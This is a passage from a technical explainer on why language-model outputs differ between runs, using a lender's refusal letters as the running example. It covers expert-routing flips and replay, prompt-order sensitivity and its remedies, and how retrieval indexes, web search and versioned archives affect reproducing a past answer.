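*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) seems to contradict this by finding that the router is the most noise-resistant part of the MoE layer. The experiments used OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and picks eight. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's output whether a sentence had moral content, then added random noise to different parts of the layer. The classifiers' accuracy fell below 60% at an average noise level of 0.6 in the combined output, 1.8 in the individual experts' outputs, and 9.56 in the router's scores. In half of the layers, accuracy stayed at or above 60% even with the highest level of router noise, 10.

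The router's scores normally vary by only about 0.5, so the strongest noise, at about 20 times that scale, must have changed most of its choices. The classifiers still worked because almost every expert carried the information they needed. When Reblitz-Richardson tested the 1,024 combinations of expert and layer separately, 1,020 gave an accuracy above 75%. The result therefore shows that this kind of information survives when the router picks other experts, not that the router keeps picking the same ones.

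Li used the Jaccard index to compare the experts chosen in a 3-billion-parameter IBM model with and without noise in each layer's input. Even low noise settings changed many of the choices, most of all in the last four layers and a few earlier groups of layers. However, Li scaled the noise in each number to the length of the whole vector. For a vector of 1,500 numbers, the 1% setting makes the noise about 39% as long as an average token vector. Rounding would cause far less noise, so the experiment is better evidence about which layers are sensitive than about how often choices flip on a server.

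Changed choices can still affect the quality of a model's predictions. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, measured this in OLMoE by simulating 4-bit storage of the attention calculations that a server keeps for earlier tokens. The method compares the model's prediction error, L, in three main runs:

1. Run the model normally and record its expert choices.
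2. Run it with 4-bit storage and let the router choose again.
3. Run it with 4-bit storage but force the choices and weights from the first run.

The share of the damage that comes through routing is then

routing share = (L₂ − L₃) / (L₂ − L₁)

Gu's estimate was 31% (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%), and a repeat planned in advance gave 23%. With real rather than simulated 4-bit storage, the estimate was 19%, but the interval ran from −11% to 39%, so that test alone can't establish an effect.

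A different expert can also improve a prediction. In another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful changes of expert raised the prediction error by 0.204 and helpful ones lowered it by 0.182, so they nearly cancelled out. The gap between the scores partly predicted whether the choice of expert would change, but it was no better than chance at separating harmful changes from helpful ones, which makes it hard to decide which to correct.

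These results are consistent because the studies measure different things. When two experts have nearly the same score, a tiny disturbance can swap them, and the replacement may preserve broad information and perform about as well on average. The exact logits still change, so the swap can change which of two nearly tied reasons appears in the lender's letter.

### Replaying the expert choices

Developers can prevent different choices by recording them once and forcing the model to use them again. Ma and colleagues developed this method, which they call rollout routing replay, to keep reinforcement learning stable. The inference engine saves the set of chosen experts for each token and layer. The training engine computes its own scores s′ but uses the saved set S:

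gᵢ = exp(s′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s′ⱼ), where i is in S and the sum runs over S

In the near-tie example, the saved set is A and B. If the second engine scores B at 1.872 and C at 1.873, it still uses B and gives it a weight of 0.392. The score difference now changes the output only slightly, as it would in a dense model.

Ma and colleagues estimated the divergence between the two engines by averaging r − 1 − ln r over all tokens, where r is the ratio of the probabilities the engines gave each token. Replay lowered the divergence from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. If every token's probability differed by the same percentage, that percentage would have fallen from about 5.5% to 3.9%. Large disagreements became about ten times rarer. A dense model, Qwen3-8B, had a divergence of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, so replay removed almost 90% of the gap between the two models. Because replay intervenes on the routing itself, this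 result is stronger evidence than the comparison by Yu and colleagues for the claim that different expert choices cause most of the extra divergence. The dense model also differs in other ways, so the 90% is only approximate.

Replay also stopped training from collapsing in their experiments, though it slowed training by 3.45%. The engine already keeps its calculations for text that several requests share, such as the lender's standard instructions. It can store the routing choices with those calculations, so it doesn't have to process the text again to recover the choices.

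The same technique could help a host recompute an old letter on new server software if the host had logged the expert choices. It needs the same weights, because the saved numbers would refer to different experts in another model. It also doesn't remove ordinary rounding differences. The remaining divergence of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ is small, but it could still change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, so a host that needs exactly the same text must also control the arithmetic.

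## The order of the input

The lender's software may retrieve the same three policy passages for two requests but put them into the prompt in a different order. Although the order wouldn't change the policy's meaning for a human reader, it changes the prompt, so the model may generate a different letter even with greedy decoding and exact arithmetic.

### Why order matters to a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which attention passes information between tokens. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, write the attention calculation for token i in a form that shows where order comes in:

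yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ W(xⱼ + p(i, j))

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers for token j, W is a matrix of learned weights, and αᵢⱼ is the weight given to token j when the model processes token i. The position encoding p(i, j) depends on token j's position, either in the whole text or relative to token i. The causal mask M is 1 if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise, so the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones.

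Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens, and a sum is the same in any order, so the order of the input can affect the result only through the position encoding and the mask. The mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. Suppose the instructions come first and take up 200 tokens, and each passage takes up 100. Passage B then occupies positions 301 to 400 whether the order is A, B, C or C, B, A. Its tokens attend to passage A in the first order and to passage C in the second, so the numbers that represent B differ.

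The mask is enough to make a model sensitive to input order, even without position encoding. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, removed the encoding from a small model, Gemma 2B, and trained it on school science questions. Its accuracy averaged 36% over all orders of the answer options, but it got only 15% of the questions right regardless of the order.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, separated the two causes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. They gave it 75 multiple-choice questions, each with its four answers in all 24 orders. The first difference between orders appeared in the output of the first attention step. They then fixed the positions, the mask or both to match one reference order, regardless of where the answers stood in the prompt.

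| Positions | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| As in the prompt | As in the prompt | 49% |
| Held fixed | As in the prompt | 20% |
| As in the prompt | Held fixed | 27% |
| Held fixed | Held fixed | 96% |

Fixing only one made the answers less stable, probably because the positions and the mask then implied different orders, which never happens in training.

### How the order changes by accident

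Retrieval software and the programs that schedule tool calls usually determine the order of the material in a prompt. Customers don't choose this order, and it can change without anyone deciding to change it.

Tied similarity scores are one cause of changes in the order of retrieved passages. If two passages have the same score, the search program may return them in the order it stored them or the order its machines responded. Rebuilding the index can reverse them, and rounding can reverse passages whose scores are almost tied. A tie at the cutoff can also change which passages the program retrieves.

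Databases can also change the order of the input. If a query doesn't specify a sort order, the database may return the customer's two late payments in a different order after routine maintenance. In JSON, a common text format for data, the order of the fields has no meaning, so after a software update a program may write the customer's debt before the income instead of after it.

When an assistant calls several tools at once, the order of the input can also vary, because the tools finish at different times. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building such assistants, notes that storing results in the order they finish makes replays differ from run to run, while storing them in the order of the calls keeps replays stable. LangGraph, a widely used framework, returns results in call order, and did so in all 33 turns that made several calls in *Verified Detection and Prevention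 of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). However, the calls still took effect in the order they finished, so if one call updates the customer's file and another reads it, the contents of the prompt can differ between runs even when the results are in the same order.

Some of these changes have little effect. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) shuffled the JSON fields given to models with a chart, and the models' scores for the chart, which were around 8, moved by at most 0.19 points.

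### Five documents in 120 orders

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two models with about 8 billion parameters on all 120 (5!) possible orders of the five documents retrieved for each question. The prompts were short, with less than 1,000 tokens of documents in total. For each order, the study recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers inside the model) at the last token before the answer.

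Hidden states that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but formed separate groups in the later ones, with each group leading mostly to one answer. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues clustered the hidden states, generated an answer from the state nearest each cluster's centre, and checked whether the other states in the cluster had led to the same answer. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 score for this match (100 is perfect) rose from 69 in layer 8 to 84 in layer 32. The order of the documents had therefore largely determined the answer before the model wrote its first token.

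They also measured how often reordering could produce a wrong answer. For 1,000 questions, they kept the document that contained the answer in one position and reordered the others. The right-hand column gives the rates after the training described below.

| Position of the document with the answer | Llama-3-8B | After Stable-RAG training |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8% | 28.3% |
| 2nd | 71.4% | 54.7% |
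| 3rd | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| 4th | 85.5% | 72.6% |
| 5th | 84.4% | 73.0% |

Even with the right document first, the order of the other four could lead to a wrong answer on half of the questions. This is a worst-case rate, and a single random order reduces accuracy much less. Shuffling the documents lowered the accuracy of a version of the model with ordinary fine-tuning by between 2 and 6 percentage points.

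Stable-RAG training uses the clusters to pair better answers with worse ones. If the model answered a question correctly with some document orders and incorrectly with others, the most common correct answer is the better one. If the documents don't contain the answer, the better response is "I don't know". Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, then adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely.

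This raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three question sets from 45.7% to 52.3%. Part of the improvement comes simply from training on correct answers. Without the comparison across orders, the same method reached 44.8% on one of the sets, while Stable-RAG reached 48.1%. In one of six comparisons, the simpler method did slightly better than Stable-RAG. Training takes a few hours on two GPUs. The trained model is still sensitive to order, as the table shows.

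### Simple questions and stronger models

The order of the input can change a model's answer to even a trivial question. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models whether a short list contained a given word or number. They tried every order of the three or four elements and thousands of phrasings, more than 60 million prompts in total. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) doesn't contain "East", but answered incorrectly for (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

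The models were right 98.6% of the time on average. The share of questions whose answer changed with the order was much higher than the error rate, because one wrong answer across the 24 orders is enough to make a question inconsistent. An error rate of 1% could make up to 24% of the questions inconsistent if each error fell on a different question.

Recent frontier models do better but are still sensitive to order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, using six orders for each question. The table shows how often at least one of the six answers differed.

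| Model | Reordered passages | Reordered whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |

Order caused only some of these changes. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers changed for 20% of questions across six orders, but they changed for 11% even when it received the same order six times at temperature zero. So order accounts for only about half of the instability on that task. Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control only on Gemini models. They also couldn't set the temperature to zero for Claude and ChatGPT, so the figures for those models include an unknown amount of variation from random sampling.

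The effect of input order depends heavily on the type of task. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating short lists of options changed the answers of gemma4-31b, an open model, on at most 2.4% of easy classification questions. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) had models process many cases in a single prompt and placed cases with particular labels at chosen positions. The gap between the best and worst arrangement was at least 40 percentage points for every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lender that put fifty refused applications into one prompt to save money would take a much greater risk than one that sent them separately.

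### "Lost in the Middle" and later findings

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used a document less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, placing the document with the answer at five positions among 20 documents. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle. For DeepSeek's models, the differences shrank further when they reasoned at length before answering, which helped them compare conflicting documents and identify the relevant one.

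*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the structure of transformers gives the middle of the input less influence, even before training. This may explain where the bias starts, but the results for GPT-5.2 show that a trained model can largely overcome it. According to research summarised in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the bias matters less in practice than in tests because an unfavourable position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as useful ones.

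As with temperature, a small gap in average accuracy can hide many changed answers, because moving a document can correct some and spoil others.

### A fixed sort

The easiest remedy is to put everything into a fixed order before it reaches the model. The lender's software can sort passages by document and paragraph number, add a sorting instruction to every database query, write JSON fields in alphabetical order, and store tool results in the order the tools were called. Sorting by similarity score is less reliable, because passages with nearly equal scores can still swap places.

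A fixed sort stops order from causing variation between runs, but the output still depends on the order. Suppose the order A, B, C leads to a letter about the customer's time in the job, and C, B, A leads to one about debt. If the sort gives A, B, C, it always produces the first letter. The order affects every customer whose request retrieves these passages in the same way, and rerunning the request won't reveal the effect. The order can also change later, for example when a policy revision renumbers the paragraphs.

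### Averaging over orders

To remove the dependence, the software can run every order and combine the results. For a multiple-choice question, it takes a majority vote. For a letter, it could average the probabilities of each next token t over all n! orders π of the n passages:

p̄(t) = (1 / n!) Σ_π p(t | π)

It would then pick a token from the average, append it to the text in all the runs and repeat. Three passages need six runs, five need 120 and ten need about 3.6 million. Running only the n rotations of a list of n passages takes much less compute, but Egressy and Stühmer point out that it doesn't guarantee the same answer for every starting order.

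Running the input in a few different orders can still be useful. Across 26 combinations of model, task and dataset, Paruchuri and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.9% with one order, 64.8% with a vote over three and 64.0% with a vote over six. Running two orders and answering only when they agreed also gave 64.8%, measured on the 80% of questions that were answered. The lender could have a person check the letter when two orders give different results.

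### Changing the positions and the mask

Set-Based Prompting, the method of McIlroy-Young and colleagues, removes the order of the passages from the model's calculations in a single run. It makes two changes:

1. Every passage starts at the same position. If the instructions end at position 200, passages A, B and C all start at 201. If the longest has 120 tokens, the text after the passages starts at 321.
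2. The mask blocks attention between passages. A token in B can take in the instructions and earlier tokens in B, but nothing in A or C. The text after the passages can take in all three.

Swapping two passages then changes neither p nor M, so in exact arithmetic every token gets the same result. This holds only if the passages have no labels such as "Passage 1", because the labels would encode their order.

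The method needs no training, but it gives the model a kind of input unlike any it was trained on. The model also can't use one passage to interpret another, which could matter if B contains an exception to A. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the method with ordinary prompts on a broad test of knowledge, using all 24 orders of the answers. For the Llama 2 models, the method's accuracy was within or above the middle half of the results for ordinary prompts. For Llama 3, it was as low as with the worst order. In a test with ten documents, dividing them into a few groups worked better than treating all ten as unordered, but the order within or between groups then matters again.

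Set-LLM, by Egressy and Stühmer, also restarts the positions for each item of a set and blocks attention between items. It removes the causal mask from the rest of the prompt, so tokens there can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Blocking is still necessary because, without it, all the tokens of "Paris is great" and "London is awful" could attend to each other. Since both items start at the same position, the model couldn't then tell which city is great.

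This changes the model more, so it needs fine-tuning, which took one to four hours on one GPU for each set of questions. An ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% on the science questions but answered just 23.7% of them correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures because its answers never changed with the order. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat a majority vote over the orders in 16 of 20 comparisons. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well Set-LLM would write a letter from policy passages.

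Rounding can still make the output depend on order, because the GPU may add the same numbers in a different sequence. Egressy and Stühmer ran their tests in 32-bit precision for this reason. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with a design like Set-Based Prompting. In BF16, 93% of the questions got the same answer in all 24 orders. This rose to 100% in FP32, and also in BF16 when the software performed the attention calculations in a fixed sequence. Without further training, however, the design lowered average accuracy in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test.

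A lender that uses a hosted model can sort its passages or compare several orders, but only the host can change the positions and the attention mask.

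## Retrieval indexes and their versions

The same request can also produce a different letter when the search returns different passages. A new paragraph elsewhere in the credit policy or an update to the search software can change which three passages are included in the prompt.

### From the policy to the prompt

Retrieval takes five steps, and something can change at each of them between two dates.

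| Step | What the software does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | splits documents into passages | the text; the splitting rule, which may separate a rule from its exception |
| Embedding | computes a list of numbers for each passage | the embedding model, the number format, the processor |
| Indexing | arranges the embeddings for fast search | the type of index, its settings, random choices, the order of insertion |
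| Searching | finds the embeddings nearest to the question's | the search settings; which copy of the index handles the request |
| Selecting | copies the top few passages into the prompt | the number of passages; competition from new ones |

Suppose that in March the search scores passage A (debt payments) at 0.82, passage B (late payments) at 0.79 and passage C (time in the current job) at 0.77. All three go into the prompt. In June the lender adds passage D, on credit card balances, which scores 0.78 for the same request. The top three are now A, B and D. Passage C is no longer part of the evidence for the letter, even though its text and score haven't changed.

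This happens to help, because the scoring program uses card balances and ignores time in the job, but it also makes the March letter harder to explain. An auditor who reruns the request in November gets a prompt with no policy passage about jobs, and might conclude that the model invented the second reason, although the March prompt contained such a passage.

### Exact search, clusters and graphs

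Exact search compares the question's embedding with every stored embedding and keeps the highest scores. Apart from rounding and ties, the result depends only on the embeddings. Search time grows with the number of passages, and *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes exact search impractical for millions or billions of them. Large collections therefore use an approximate index, which examines only some of the embeddings and can miss a passage that belongs in the top few. A credit policy with a few thousand passages doesn't need an approximate index, but vector databases often build one anyway.

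An inverted file index (IVF) sorts the embeddings into clusters. The software starts with random cluster centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats. For each question, the search finds the nearest few centres and scans only their clusters. With 10,000 passages in 100 clusters of equal size, scanning five clusters takes 500 comparisons, plus 100 with the centres. The search misses the highest-scoring passage if it lies just across a border, in an unscanned cluster. Rebuilding the index from other random centres moves the borders, which can change the passages the search misses.

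A hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index is a graph in which each passage has links to some of its neighbours. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, arrange the graph in layers. The bottom layer contains every passage, and a random draw determines how far up each one goes:

highest layer = ⌊−ln(U) × m⌋

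U is a random number between 0 and 1, m is a setting, and the brackets mean rounding down. If m is 1 / ln 16, or about 0.36, one passage in 16 reaches the layer above the bottom and one in 256 reaches the layer above that. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the question. When no neighbour is closer, it drops down a layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest passages it has found and stops when the nearest unexplored candidate is further from the question than the furthest passage on the list.

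When the software adds a passage to the graph, it creates links to and from older passages. If an older passage then has more links than the limit allows, the software removes some of them. This can cut a path that earlier searches followed, so an old passage can disappear from the results even though its score still ranks in the top three.

The order of insertion also affects search results. Malkov and Yashunin expected the effect to be slight. Martinico and colleagues measured it on 8.8 million text passages with hnswlib, the standard HNSW library. Inserting the passages in random order instead of file order increased the share of the true top ten that the library found by an average of 2 percentage points.

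*CCD-Level and Load-Aware Thread Orchestration for In-Memory Vector ANNS on Multi-Core CPUs* (2026) reports that building an HNSW graph index of 1 to 100 million embeddings takes several minutes to hours, while building an IVF index takes seconds to a few minutes. Operators of large graph indexes therefore have a reason to update them rather than rebuild them after every change. A graph updated this way depends on the collection's history as well as its current contents, so the current documents alone may not be enough to recreate it.

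### Repeated runs, new documents and new models

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) tests these sources of change separately with the ReproRAG framework. ReproRAG uses FAISS, a popular search library, and documents from MS MARCO, a public test collection.

To test repetition alone, they computed the embeddings once, stored them, and fixed the random seeds and the number of threads (streams of work a processor runs side by side). They then built each index five times and ran the same queries on each build. Exact search, IVF, HNSW and LSH (a method based on random projections) all returned the same documents in the same order every time. So did searches on a GPU and searches split across four machines.

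The embeddings were just as repeatable. Three models produced identical numbers in all five runs, in each of four number formats. Software settings meant to enforce repeatability did not change the numbers, and the models ran 10 to 15% faster without them. However, every run embedded the same texts, so the test doesn't cover a server that embeds a question together with other customers' requests. Changing the number format shifted the embeddings by a distance of about 0.0006 between FP32 and FP16 and about 0.006 between FP32 and BF16. The researchers did not test whether shifts of this size change the search results.

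The results changed much more when the collection grew. Wang, Tallent and colleagues indexed about 7,920 documents and recorded the top 50 for each of 100 queries. They then added about 1,980 documents without rebuilding the index and searched again. On average, 79% of the old top 50 remained with HNSW, 81% with IVF and 80% with LSH. With HNSW, the share for individual queries ranged from 64% to 92%. The documents that remained were always in the same order.

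This turnover is weak evidence about approximate indexes, because exact search would have produced about as much. The original 7,920 documents make up 80% of the enlarged collection of 9,900. If the new documents resemble the old ones, about 40 of the new top 50 under exact search will be old documents. Their scores haven't changed, so they will be the best 40 of the original 50, in the same order. The test had no exact index for comparison.

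The lender can use the same reasoning to estimate roughly how many requests new passages will affect. If it adds five passages to a policy of 500, and they are no more relevant to refusals than the rest, a new passage should reach the top three for about 3% of requests. Five new passages in a chapter on refusals would affect far more requests.

Changing the embedding model had the largest effect. Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran an exact search over 5,000 documents, so the type of index couldn't have caused any differences. BGE and E5, two models made for search, had 54% of their top 50 documents in common. Qwen3-0.6B-Base shared fewer, 45% with BGE and 43% with E5, possibly because it is a general language model. Two random selections would share only 1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but the models ranked their shared documents quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.32 to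 0.38.

Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a lender that switches embedding models has to recompute all its embeddings. The prompt could then contain different passages even if the policy text hasn't changed. ReproRAG measures only the retrieved documents, so its results don't show how often different passages would change the reasons in a letter.

### Indexes that depend on thread timing

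The same passages can produce different HNSW graphs when software inserts many of them at once on separate threads, as most software does to save time. Locks stop two threads from changing the same list of links simultaneously, but *ParlayANN* (Manohar, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2023) explains that the graph then depends on the order in which threads obtain the locks. For example, if two threads are inserting passages D and E, the search for E's neighbours can pass through D only if D goes in first, so E's links may depend on the order.

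Manohar and colleagues avoid the locks by working in batches:

1. The software inserts passages in batches that double in size, up to 2% of the collection.
2. Every passage in a batch looks for neighbours in the graph as it stood before the batch, so the threads can't affect each other.
3. The software groups the new links by the older passage they lead to, then decides for each older passage which links to keep.

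In November 2026, Martinico and colleagues described a version of this method in their library kANNolo. With a fixed seed, two builds for the same type of processor are identical to the byte. Building an index of a million embeddings took 25.6 seconds, the same as with hnswlib, which uses locks, so repeatable construction doesn't have to be slower.

Index builds can also vary for reasons other than locks. *Building Navigable Graphs Without Search in Three Composable Stages* (2026) traces the variation in another graph builder to a fresh random seed for each build, a step that removes duplicates in varying order, and a random number generator shared by several threads. Fixing all three made the graphs built with 32 and 64 threads byte-identical, but two builds with 100 million embeddings still differed in a few bytes.

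These findings are compatible with ReproRAG's perfect scores. Wang, Tallent and colleagues fixed the number of threads, which removes the timing problem if that number was one. They also compared search results rather than graphs, and different graphs often return the same documents. An index that finds 99% of the true top ten still misses one document in every ten searches on average, and a rebuilt graph may miss a different one.

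Busy services keep several copies of an index, called replicas, and send each request to one of them. Manohar and colleagues warn that varying builds can be a serious problem for replication and crash recovery, since separately built copies may not match. Replicas also differ while an update is spreading. If passage D has reached one replica but not another, two requests in the same second can get different third passages, D from one replica and C from the other. A record of the policy officially in force would be the same for both letters.

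Replicas on different processors can hold different embeddings of the same text. In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) embedded five short sentences with the same model on a Windows PC and a MacBook. The first five numbers of the first embedding all differed between the machines, by 0.00000003 to 0.00000013. Differences this small could swap the order of two passages whose scores are practically tied, but not C and D, whose scores are 0.01 apart.

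Gudur's remedy is to store embeddings as multiples of 1/65,536 and search them with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every processor. An index of 10,000 embeddings stayed bit-for-bit identical when Gudur moved it from one type of processor to the other, and its top-ten results overlapped 99.8% with an ordinary index's. The embedding model still uses ordinary arithmetic, so the same question can have slightly different embeddings on two machines.

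### Live web search

Some assistants search the web instead of a fixed collection. Their operators control neither the documents nor the index and can't restore an earlier state of either.

For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 consumer questions in German to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over about six weeks. The Jaccard index between the sources cited on consecutive days averaged 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. Two lists of ten sources that share five have an index of 0.33. When they repeated the same questions within 24 hours, the averages were similar, at 0.32 to 0.43. Most of the daily variation can therefore occur without any change in the web or the search index.

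Much of the variation between runs arises when the model writes its search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet to the small model GPT-5.4 nano with web search, through an interface that also returns the queries. The model writes about four queries for each question, and it writes them afresh on every run. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. All 22,315 cited pages were among those the search had returned, so the wording of a query can determine which sources are available for the answer.

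To separate this noise from real change, someone has to ask the same question at least twice on the same occasion. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. Let c be the probability that a source is in the set the engine uses for a question on a given day, and π the probability that an answer shows the source when it is in that set. With one answer a day,

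P(source appears) = c × π

With one answer per day, a log can't distinguish a source that is always in the set but appears in half of the answers (c = 1, π = 0.5) from a source that is in the set on a random half of the days and always appears on those days (c = 0.5, π = 1), however many days the log covers. Two answers on the same day make it possible to distinguish them. When the first answer includes the source, the second answer also includes it half of the time if c = 1 and π = 0.5, and every time if c = 0.5 and π = 1.

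Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 questions, three times each, on 12 occasions over six days and compared the websites it cited. Their company sells such measurements. The average Jaccard index of the cited websites was 0.304 between answers from the same occasion and 0.279 between answers from different days. Differences between repeats on the same occasion accounted for 66% of the variance in whether a website appeared, while day and occasion together accounted for less than 4%.

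Six days is too short to show slower changes. Chen and Koudas collected daily answers for 90 days and counted each page's citations in successive two-week windows. For ChatGPT, windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation between pages of the same website, and windows ten weeks apart shared only 14%. The figures were 47% and 29% for Gemini, and 22% and zero for Perplexity. An auditor who repeats a web search eight months later will probably find mostly different sources, however many times they run it.

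The amount of change also depends on the question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) tested an assistant for academic literature by asking it the same questions twice. The share of references in the first report that reappeared in the second ranged from 34% to 95% across questions.

Search services can also cite pages that no longer exist. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers published 27 articles, some about invented concepts, and queried ten AI search services every day. The researchers deleted the articles after 11 days, but several services still cited them during the remaining four days of the test, probably from stored copies or indexes that had not yet been updated. An auditor who follows such a citation will not find the page, even though the service may have used its text.

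### Searching the policy as it stood in March

A lender that controls its own documents can keep their history. Prajapati (2026), in *LiveVectorLake*, describes a prototype that works as follows:

1. It splits each document into paragraphs and computes a hash of each one, a short code that changes when the text does.
2. When a new version of the document arrives, it compares the hashes and computes embeddings only for new or changed paragraphs.
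3. It gives every version of a paragraph a start date and an end date. The current version has no end date.
4. It puts the current versions in an HNSW index and keeps all versions in a separate archive.

To search the policy as of date t, the software loads the archive, keeps the versions for which

start date ≤ t < end date

and compares each of them with the question. For a letter from 14 March, this excludes passage D, which starts in June. Passage C returns to third place, and any passage that the lender has since revised appears in its March wording.

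Prajapati tested the system on a laptop with 100 synthetic documents in five versions each, and all 20 test questions about past dates gave the right result. A search for a past policy took a median of 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough for an audit, compared with 65 milliseconds for the current policy. Updates required processing 10 to 15% of the content, against 85 to 95% with a standard method that embeds every updated document again. The archive contained about ten times as many paragraphs as the current index. A real archive could be far larger, and searches would slow down as it grew.

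The reconstruction shows which passages were available on 14 March, but it may not show which ones the assistant retrieved. The original search used the HNSW index, while the historical search compares every valid paragraph, so the reconstruction will include any passage the original search missed. The system also writes each change to the archive up to a second before the index, so the two can briefly differ.

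Keeping the index itself solves the first problem. *ANNLib* (2026) describes space-efficient snapshots of a whole approximate index, including its links. A search of the March snapshot with the March settings should miss the same passages as the original search, provided the question's embedding is the same.

Another approach is to put all versions in one graph and filter by date. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) does this by fetching ten times as many candidates as it needs and discarding those from the wrong date. To return three passages, it fetches 30, so it can miss the right version if 30 others score higher. Chung and Zhao (2026), in *A Versioned Unified Graph Index for Dynamic Timestamp-Aware Nearest Neighbor Search*, avoid this with a graph that records when each link is valid, so the search follows only links valid in the chosen period.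 Their index handled up to five times as many queries per second as methods that filter the results or keep separate graphs for different periods.

The memory store also records when each fact is valid and when the system had it on record. A lender needs both. If a new rule takes effect on 1 June but staff load it on 5 June, a letter from 3 June rests on the old rule. A search for the rule in effect on 3 June would wrongly return the new one.

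### Old and new versions in one index

Old versions kept in the searchable index can appear in search results unless the software filters them out. Two versions of passage B may differ only in one percentage, so their embeddings would be almost the same and both could reach the top three. They would then contradict each other and take a place that another passage would have had.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library. Someone asks about a setting in version 2.0, but the setting only exists from version 2.1 onwards. An ordinary similarity search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the version number in the question has little effect on the embedding and the later pages all discuss the setting.

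VersionRAG identifies the document and version that a question refers to and searches only the passages with those labels. In a test with four language models on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents, ordinary retrieval answered 34% to 58% correctly, depending on the model. Adding the version structure raised this to between 79% and 87%. A simple filter on version labels did almost as well as a graph of versions (85.5% against 86.1% with the one model used for this comparison), so a lender could get most of the benefit by labelling its passages.

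Law resembles a credit policy more closely than software does. On 547 questions about five amended UK Acts of Parliament, accuracy was 21–26% with ordinary retrieval and 68–75% with the full system. In both tests, one language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers, but hand checks of samples found few errors.

Some questions cannot be answered from any single version. If passage B counts late payments over the past twelve months and an earlier version counted them over the past six, the change may not be described in either text. The full system therefore compares consecutive versions in advance and stores a description of each difference. Without these descriptions, accuracy on such questions about software fell by an average of 28 percentage points. Indexing each additional version used 5,200 to 5,700 language-model tokens.

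Gaps in the archive make the answers less precise. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, the share of questions for which the system identified the exact version that introduced a change fell from 82% to 20%. It still identified the correct interval between two remaining versions for 85% of the questions. A lender that has kept only its January and July policies may be able to show that a rule changed between them, but not which wording applied on 14 March.

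### When the lender has to delete a passage

Keeping a complete history of an index can conflict with a duty to erase data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in some circumstances to have an organisation erase their personal data. A credit policy normally contains no personal data, but an index that also covers earlier letters or notes of phone calls does.

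When someone deletes a paragraph in LiveVectorLake, the software removes it from the current index but only marks it as "deleted" in the archive. Searches of past dates still work because the archive keeps the text. Erasing the paragraph completely would require removing its text and embedding from the archive and from every snapshot and replica.

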